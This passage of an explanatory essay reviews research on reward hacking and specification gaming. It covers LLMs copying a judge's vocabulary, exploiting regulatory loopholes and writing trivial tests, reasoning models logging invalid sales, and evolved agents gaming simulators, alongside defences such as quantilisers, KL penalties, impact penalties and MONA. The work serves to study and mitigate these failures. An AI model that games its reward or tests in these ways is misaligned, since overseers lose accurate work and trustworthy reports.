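Abdi and colleagues also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which method performs better. On Countdown with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues reported scores of 37.3% with evolution and 31.0% with their best reinforcement learning method, while Abdi and colleagues reported 53.0% with evolution and 56.4% with GRPO. Differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the conflicting results.

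The findings on side effects are easier to reconcile because Qiu and colleagues measured changes in behaviour on a few short questions, whereas Abdi and colleagues measured changes in weights and in one other ability, using a smaller model and a different task. A model can stay close to its original behaviour on some questions while losing skills that those questions don't test. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites research in which forgetting correlated with KL divergence from the original model, and other work attributing GRPO's stability to training on the model's own current answers. On this evidence, neither method has fewer side effects in general. Evolution avoided producing nonsense under a length reward, while GRPO better preserved an unrelated ability.

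### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt optimisation can also exploit a scorer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system in which an AI judge checked whether a model's explanations matched the expected reasons. One change to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share of reported defects that were real did not change.

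Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared several search methods that could each try the same number of answers. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. A language model read the rules and proposed plans, without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the results.

| Search | Known loopholes found | Plans that used a known loophole |
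|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with feedback | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Under every method except best-of-n, each successful exploit led to a new rule against it, which was added to the model's next prompt. Reinforcement learning and repeated prompting both received this feedback, so comparing them is the fairest test of the effect of changing the weights. An AI judge rated the plans from evolutionary prompt search as more harmful than those from reinforcement learning, but also as vaguer and less feasible. Liu and colleagues suspect that the search produced invented details about institutions.

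In one social media environment, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting. Wahi warns against treating this ratio as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning can hack the reward, and offers a framework for comparing changes to weights, selection among answers and changes to text. For each method, the framework separates the policies the method could produce within its budget from those a particular search will find. If every policy available through prompts is also available through training, the worst exploit available through training is at least as bad as the worst available through prompts, though a prompt search may still find a bad exploit sooner.

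### Why distance doesn't rank the methods

A standard inequality limits how much the proxy's average error can rise as a model moves away from the original. If the error always lies within a range of width M, moving K nats can increase the average by at most M√(K/2), whether the method changes weights, selects outputs or changes prompts. Moving further therefore allows a larger increase in error, but the bound can be very loose, so the method that moves a model furthest is not necessarily the most dangerous. In the rare-exploit example, M is 2 and the bound for best-of-16 is about 1.2, but the average error rises by only 0.03.

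Wahi's counterexample has three worthless outputs, each with an original probability of one third. The proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1. One method can keep the original probabilities or move to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280 nats. Another can keep them or move to about 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a distance of only 0.013 nats. The greatest possible overestimate is one third for the first method and 0.4 for the second, because the longer move makes the overrated output less likely, while the shorter one makes it more likely.

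A larger illustration uses five outputs and two proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Original probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The original model has an average true value of 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises this to 0.68 at n = 8, because most winners are then good outputs such as c. With 100 candidates, the rare outputs win so often that the average drops to 0.29, and it approaches 0.10 as n grows further. Wahi models training the weights as reweighting by exp(score/β), which raises the average to a peak of 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at the highest pressure tested. Wahi represents prompts by a family of policies that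 can shift probability towards either the rare outputs or the most common one, but only in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount. Under proxy A, the average for this family ends at 0.60, because the policies can't put all their probability on e.

The limit on prompts gives no such protection under proxy B, because output a is already common and even a restricted method can reach it. The average true value falls to 0.04. Best-of-n and reweighting make things worse from the start. The family of prompts is the same in both cases, so whether its limits help depends on where the proxy's error is. These are exact calculations on invented numbers, and real prompts may behave very differently from Wahi's family.

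The illustration also shows why limiting a prompt's length differs from limiting KL divergence, because one added line can change behaviour drastically while a long addition may have little effect. Engineers can read a prompt more easily than a set of weights, but they still have to test the prompt's effects.

Many systems combine these methods. An engineer may optimise a prompt, select the best of several answers, and train the model on the selected answers. The best-of-n formula then gives the distance from the model with the new prompt, not from the original model. If the new prompt raised the probability of the rare exploit from 0.001 to 0.05, best-of-16 would return it 56% of the time instead of 1.6%. Training on those answers could then change the weights so that the exploit would remain even if the engineer restored the old prompt.

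## What limits on the optimiser prevent and where they fail

Engineers who can't fix a proxy sometimes limit the optimiser instead. They may restrict the policies it chooses from, stop it early, keep it close to a trusted model or limit how far ahead it plans. Changing only the limit, with the proxy fixed, also tests what causes side effects.

### Fewer policies to choose from

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy hackable, because switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true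 reward. This definition does not depend on the path the optimiser takes.

A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it alone. The proxy gives some policies of different value the same score, such as cleaning the kitchen and cleaning nothing, but it never ranks the worse policy higher.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic one day in a thousand and otherwise doing nothing has an average proxy score of 0.001 and a true value of 0.001. Cleaning the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Doing nothing also scores 0 on the proxy, so adding even a tiny chance of cleaning the attic gives the much worse policy the higher score.

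Skalse and colleagues proved that if the optimiser can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the optimiser to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because the proof requires only a continuous range of policies and both restrictions leave one.

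For finite lists, however, Skalse and colleagues stated that any list with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly. The result fails if the policies lie on a single line when we plot how often each takes every action in every state, as any two policies do. With two policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them. Three policies can allow a useful simplification. If the robot can clean nothing, the kitchen, or both the attic and the bedroom, the true values are 0, 1 and 2, and the two-room proxy gives 0, 0 and 2, which ties the first two policies without reversing any pair.

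A short list of approved policies therefore blocks every side effect that only unlisted policies cause. But the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the attic-only proxy fails even on a list of only two policies. Training a neural network also rarely amounts to choosing from such a list, because it adjusts action probabilities continuously.

A hackable proxy may still do no harm. An optimiser that maximises the two-room proxy ends with at least two clean rooms, so a robot that began by cleaning only the kitchen could lose value during optimisation but not at the end. Skalse and colleagues add that some reversals hardly matter in practice, because an optimiser is unlikely to find a complex policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

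### Stopping where the path bends

Early stopping leaves all the policies available but cuts the search short. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when this helps. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The possible policies then fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that may have many dimensions, and every reward is a linear function on it. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route moves in a straight line until it meets a side of the polytope, then turns to follow that side.

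In an invented two-dimensional example, a warehouse robot packs and checks parcels. Packing a parcel takes twice as long as checking one, so in an hour the robot can pack at most 5 parcels, check at most 10, or divide the time between the two tasks. The proxy counts only parcels packed, while the true objective gives equal weight to parcels packed and parcels checked.

| Stage | Packed | Checked | Proxy | True objective |
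|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with some idle time | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The robot has no idle time left | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Highest proxy score | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the first stretch, the robot packs more parcels without doing fewer checks. After the bend, it gives up two checks for each extra parcel. Neither the proxy nor the true objective changes, so the change from benefit to harm comes entirely from the boundary.

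The angle between the two objectives determines whether a bend does harm. Here the proxy points towards more packing, and the true objective points 45 degrees away from it, towards more of both. After the bend, the robot moves at 63 degrees to the proxy, on the opposite side from the true objective. The robot's direction is then 108 degrees from the true objective, which falls because the angle is more than 90 degrees.

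An engineer who doesn't know the true objective can still use this geometry if they have an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the true objective and the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepness. In the example, the steepness is 1 and θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain per unit of distance drops from 1 to 0.45 at the bend, so the robot stops there. On the steepest route this gain never increases, which is why harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

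Experiments on the idea used small artificial environments such as grids and trees, with random pairs of rewards and a range of proxies between the two rewards in each pair. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as optimisation pressure increased. The stopping rule prevented this fall in every case.

The rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true objective within the angle could fall. If each check were worth only a quarter of a parcel packed, continuing from the bend to the end would raise the warehouse robot's true value from 4 to 5. But the rule would still stop the robot at the bend if the engineer allowed for an angle of 45 degrees.

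The guarantee also depends on a correct estimate of the angle θ. An engineer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would let the robot carry on to the end, because the sine of 20 degrees is only 0.34. Neth's strategy of stopping when the true objective starts to fall doesn't require this estimate, but someone has to notice the fall. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method and data used to learn the reward, or from a limited number of expensive expert judgements.

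### Rare but enormous errors

The usual limit on a language model is the KL penalty, which discourages training from turning a very rare answer into a common one. If an answer originally had a probability of one in a million, giving it every time produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the answer must then score over 1.38 more than the average original answer to raise the training objective. The reward model was trained on typical answers, so staying near them should keep its errors small.

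Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail if the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that very high scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. A normal distribution has a light tail. With a heavy tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model.

The policy exploits the error only rarely. Suppose an answer scores above t with probability 1/t², which gives an average score of 2, and suppose the highest scores are all errors. With probability 10/t, the policy gives an answer that scores above t, and otherwise it behaves as before.

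| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL divergence in nats | New average score | Largest possible gain if scores were normal with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 | 21.8 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 22.0 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 22.0 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the model changes only one answer in 100,000, so the average quality of its answers barely changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which a policy earns a huge reward but has no more true utility than the original model. The term overstates the result, since the policy need not be worse than the original. But if the rare answers did serious harm, neither the average score nor the KL divergence would reveal it.

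The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score well, and that the result depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model's exploits could then become more extreme without increasing the divergence, provided they also became rarer or its ordinary answers got worse. They argue that once the rewards are large, worse ordinary answers reduce the model's reward less than rarer exploits do, so the ordinary answers would get worse. This is an informal argument about a toy model with three adjustable parameters.

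If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, average true utility under the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores for ordinary samples looked light-tailed in both. They also searched for unusual strings with very high scores, but the best ones were far too improbable to exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best string in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. They didn't search every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

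Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can create a new side effect. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If engineers cap its reward in both directions, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

### Selecting high scores instead

Another limit is to accept only answers that score above a threshold and choose among them at random. Its success, like that of a KL penalty, depends on the tails. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If both are normal, a high total usually comes from moderately high values of both, because an extreme value of either is so rare. If both have heavy tails, a high total usually comes almost entirely from one of them, and nearly always from the error if its tail is heavier.

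Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, strict selection eventually brings the average true value of the selected answers back to the average for all answers, as with best-of-n. Independence also guarantees that the selected answers are never worse on average than random ones.

Both methods earn a high average score from errors, but they move the policy different distances from the original. Accepting only scores above 1,000 in the table's distribution moves it 13.8 nats, because every answer is then an exploit. The penalised policy moves only 0.08 nats, because it exploits the score 1% of the time. A check on distance would therefore catch the first policy and might miss the second. With a threshold, however, the result doesn't depend on training, because every optimiser that applies the threshold faithfully gets the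 same distribution, whereas the penalised policy in the table is only one of many with a high reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule for how selective we can safely be when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal over all candidates, choosing less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from simple distributions. In another of the paper's examples, where the goal also has a heavy tail, selection becomes harmful only when it is much stronger.

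### Errors that depend on the goal

Much of this reassurance assumes that the size of the error does not depend on the true value. The same paper shows what can happen when the error has a thicker tail at lower true values, even if it averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. The highest scores then come mostly from very bad outcomes, and the average true value can fall without limit as selection gets stricter.

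The paper also simulates a recommender whose users gradually become attached to whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimates how easily users become attached. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. On the true goal, the best algorithm scored 56,539, and the algorithm with the highest proxy score scored 986. Because the recommender changes its users, the error isn't random noise around a fixed value, and a test on a fixed set of past data would miss it.

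Dependence between the goal and the error did no harm in the normal case described earlier, but it does in a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi. Here the goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, the smallest possible error is 1, and low values of the goal tend to produce large errors. As the threshold m rises, the average goal approaches 1/m^(b−1), where b is larger when the tail of the error is lighter. At a threshold of 10, the formula gives 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. A lighter tail therefore makes the damage worse, the reverse of the pattern with independent errors. Engineers who measure only how heavy the tail is could misjudge which of two proxies is safer.

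### A random choice from the top fraction

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another limit, the quantiliser, in 2016. It ranks the actions of a trusted reference policy by proxy score and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%. No action is then more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy, so expected harm is at most ten times as high. If the reference policy causes an average of 2 roubles of damage per action, the quantiliser causes an average of at most 20, whatever the errors in the proxy.

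*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) arrives at essentially the same procedure for language models. The policy with the highest proxy score, subject to a penalty on answers that become more than M times as likely as they were under the original model, draws at random from the top 1/M of that model's answers. In practice, this means sampling n answers, keeping the best n/M and returning one of them at random.

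The earlier example of a rare exploit shows how this differs from ordinary best-of-n. The original model produces the exploit with probability 0.001 and a good answer with probability 0.5, and the proxy ranks the exploit first.

| Method | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 99% | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 90% | 10% |
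| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 0% | 100% |

Drawing more candidates makes best-of-n worse here but doesn't change the other rows. Sriraman and Block proved a general version. If the reward model misranks a share ε of pairs of typical answers, the random draw's loss from reward hacking is at most about M times ε, however many candidates the system draws, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-n grows with n. They measure loss by how often an answer beats one from the original model. By this standard, best-of-n is close to the best possible method if n is chosen well, so the random draw mainly protects against setting n too high.

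The last row of the table shows the problems this limit doesn't solve. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and the right choice depends on how common the exploit is. Any harm the reference policy already causes also remains, and may become up to M times as common. The bound limits good outcomes too. If only one plan in a thousand would work, a choice from the top 10% succeeds at most 1% of the time.

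Repeated choices also weaken the bound. A system that makes six choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely as before. To keep the factor at ten, it would have to rank whole sequences and choose from the top 10% of those.

### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

A fixed fraction treats all high-scoring answers alike, including those that the reward model judges reliably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lowered each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer was. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and took a poor prediction as a sign that an answer was unlike those on which the reward model was reliable.

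They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. The network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

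| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. More surprisingly, the last column shows that choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on two of the three tests. On those tests, familiarity was a better proxy for correctness than the reward model's score. That may not hold for tasks such as creative writing, where a penalty on unusual answers could have the side effect of making all the outputs alike.

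### Staying where the proxy has been tested

When an agent acts over many steps, two policies that choose similar actions can produce very different results. A driver who takes one different turn may spend the rest of the day in another town. A method from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) therefore penalises the agent for visiting combinations of state and action more or less often than a reference policy does. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation, r, over the situations that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

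Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this method by training the agent against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. Suppose we measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and the new policy raises the proxy by g. They proved that the true reward rises by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D − g²)

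where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. If r is 0.8, g is 1 and D is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2. If the agent gets the same proxy gain by a more unusual route, with D equal to 5, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2, or −0.4. The same proxy score is thus trustworthy in one case and not in the other.

The guarantee doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. An agent that finds a new exploit is likely to be in such a situation. In tests that included simulated traffic control and pandemic policy, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method achieved. But they excluded runs that entered situations the reference policy hadn't covered, and reported separately how often this happened. They also had no principled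 way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose.

### Penalising impact

The methods above compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. Impact penalties, the alternative to holding every unmentioned attribute fixed, are based instead on what happens to the world.

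Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability across all states. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying a box along a short route, where it breaks a vase, and 9 for taking a detour. Breaking the vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach, while the detour scratches the floor and puts 2% out of reach. With a penalty weight of 1, the short route scores higher, at 9.5 to 8.98. With a weight of 4, the detour scores higher, at 8.92 to 8. With a weight of 500, the penalty exceeds the reward on both routes, so the robot does nothing.

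The baseline creates its own side effects. If the robot compares the world with its starting state, it has an incentive to stop people and nature from changing anything irreversibly. If it compares the world with what would have happened without the robot, and the penalty covers every difference, it may undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it can also remove the incentive to prevent damage that an earlier action set in motion.

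Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, measures impact by changes in the agent's own abilities. For each of several auxiliary goals, it compares how well the agent could pursue the goal after an action and after doing nothing. It penalises any difference, including an improvement. Taking a master key puts no state out of reach, so relative reachability wouldn't stop a robot from doing it, but attainable utility preservation would count the robot's new abilities as impact. The method therefore directly addresses the tendency of many objectives to favour gaining power.

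Neither penalty blocks harm that leaves these options intact. A robot that vacuums at three in the morning makes no state unreachable and gains no new abilities, but it still wakes the household.

### Looking fewer steps ahead

Some side effects benefit only an agent that plans ahead, such as spending an hour disabling a switch to earn reward for a year. Karwowski and colleagues found that training short-sighted agents made the drop in true reward less severe.

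A short horizon also limits the damage from a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers an agent that plans with an inaccurate simulator and earns between 0 and 1 unit of reward per step. The simulator can mislead the agent badly if one policy earns over 1 unit more than another in simulation but over 1 unit less in reality. The paper proves that this cannot happen when the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are never wrong by more than one percentage point and the agent's effective horizon is at most 11 steps. Reducing the maximum error to a hundredth of a percentage point extends the safe horizon to 101 steps. The theorem covers errors about consequences but not errors in the reward.

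In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a way to shorten the agent's horizon without losing all foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early action for the reward it leads to later, whereas MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in future. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to find multi-step strategies that the overseer wouldn't approve.

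In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on the program passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this. To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose a program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because the average later reward is 1 instead of 0.6. If the overseer rates thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.2, MONA favours thorough tests because the later reward doesn't influence the first step.

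MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. If the overseer prefers trivial tests because they look tidy, the model will learn to write them. MONA also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance, because a first step that looks pointless earns no approval, even if it would have led to a much better program.

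## Specification gaming in practice

Engineers often don't realise they need a limit until an optimiser exploits its absence. Researchers enjoy retelling such cases, and this affects which ones are published. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures, a "greatest hits" collection that the organisers chose from 90 submissions. A list like this can show that an exploit is possible but not how common it is, because it leaves out the runs in which the same proxy caused no trouble. A case is more useful for finding causes if someone changed the simulator, the rules or the agent and repeated the search.

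### The simulator and the rules

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to settle before its movement counted.

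Such details can determine which behaviour wins, as an invented example shows. When a rigid tower topples, its midpoint moves sideways by half the tower's height. A 20-metre tower therefore covers 10 metres, which averages 1 metre per second over a ten-second test but only 0.1 metres per second over a hundred-second test. A creature that walks at 0.5 metres per second would lose the shorter test and win the longer one. A penalty for using building material could also favour the walker by lowering the tower's score.

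Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so coarse that their undersides sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out again, and the added energy let them vibrate quickly along the ground. In response, the researchers increased the damping, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

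Sims and Cheney's team both wanted creatures that moved well, but Sims's search produced tall bodies and the Cheney team's search produced tiny ones. The projects differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but each exploit relied on a particular feature of its simulation.

Changing the proxy doesn't always remove the side effect. Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, with a heavy head on a long pole, and scored nearly ten times as high. Their height helped them this time because they could kick the foot of the pole upwards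 while falling head first.

A repair can also lead to a new exploit. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to replicate faster, so he tested each new mutant and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria made the inputs resemble those of the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors in the environment where it lived.

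Limits on the search can fail in a similar way. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, capped the processor time a program could use. It produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case from reinforcement learning, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

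DeepMind (2020) explains this as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards its goal. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are potential-based, meaning roughly that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. If a boat gains a point for every metre forward and loses one for every metre back, a full circle earns nothing, whereas each circle in CoastRunners earned the points for three more targets.

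The exploit also depended on the targets reappearing, since otherwise the boat could have scored points from them only once. OpenAI suggested that demonstrations, human feedback or experience of similar games might help, but reported no second run under different rules. The boat race therefore clearly shows that a score can differ from the intended goal, but it is weaker evidence about what would have prevented the exploit.

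### Stronger agents with the same proxy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept each proxy fixed and varied the agent. They wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on each proxy by reinforcement learning, varied the number of weights by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and measured the true reward.

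The last two columns of the table mainly describe what happened as the networks grew.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
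| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

The clearest shift came when the proxy was average speed and the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so motorway traffic sped up but the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

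Some invented figures show why stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and another is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 travel at 14 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 16, and the average over all 21 is 15.2. When the car merges, everyone takes 71 seconds to drive a kilometre. When it stops, 20 of the cars take only 62.5 seconds, but if the last one waits ten minutes before driving the same kilometre at the same speed, the average journey time rises to about 91 seconds. With fewer than seven cars on the motorway, stopping would lower the average speed, so merging would score higher on the same proxy. The exploit therefore depended on the proxy, the amount of traffic and an agent able to learn the exploit.

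In the pandemic simulation, the agent set the level of social restrictions, and the proxy covered health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted the early restrictions as a loss because they may be unpopular when there are no visible signs of infection.

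The insulin case also depends on what the designer values. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. Pan and colleagues found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall, though a patient who cared only about health would have preferred it.

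Greater capability did not always do harm. When a Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more points, which were the true objective. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. On Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first improved both rewards and then reduced the true one, although larger networks had done no harm under this proxy. The other two tests are more informative about the search, because the proxy reward hardly changed. In the traffic simulation, rounding the agent's accelerations to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered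 the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly while the proxy reward stayed similar. Higher proxy scores can't explain these two results, so the agents must have reached different behaviours with similar scores.

These results fit Marks's argument that a proxy needs to be more accurate as a system becomes more capable. But a larger network can represent more policies and may also learn differently, so varying its size doesn't separate the effect of the available policies from the effect of the search. The researchers also designed the proxies to be faulty, so five harmful cases out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxies fail.

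A designer may get little warning of the shifts. In most cases, the proxy correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even in the trained agents. Only the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed correlated negatively. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen harmful policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.1% on the pandemic proxy but 57.1% on one of the traffic proxies, and every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

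### Language models before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, the file describing one of the model's tasks is empty, but an automatic check accepts any answer in the right format. Three of the eight settings involve coding or data entry.

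They tested four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair came from further training of the first, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the five non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding settings.

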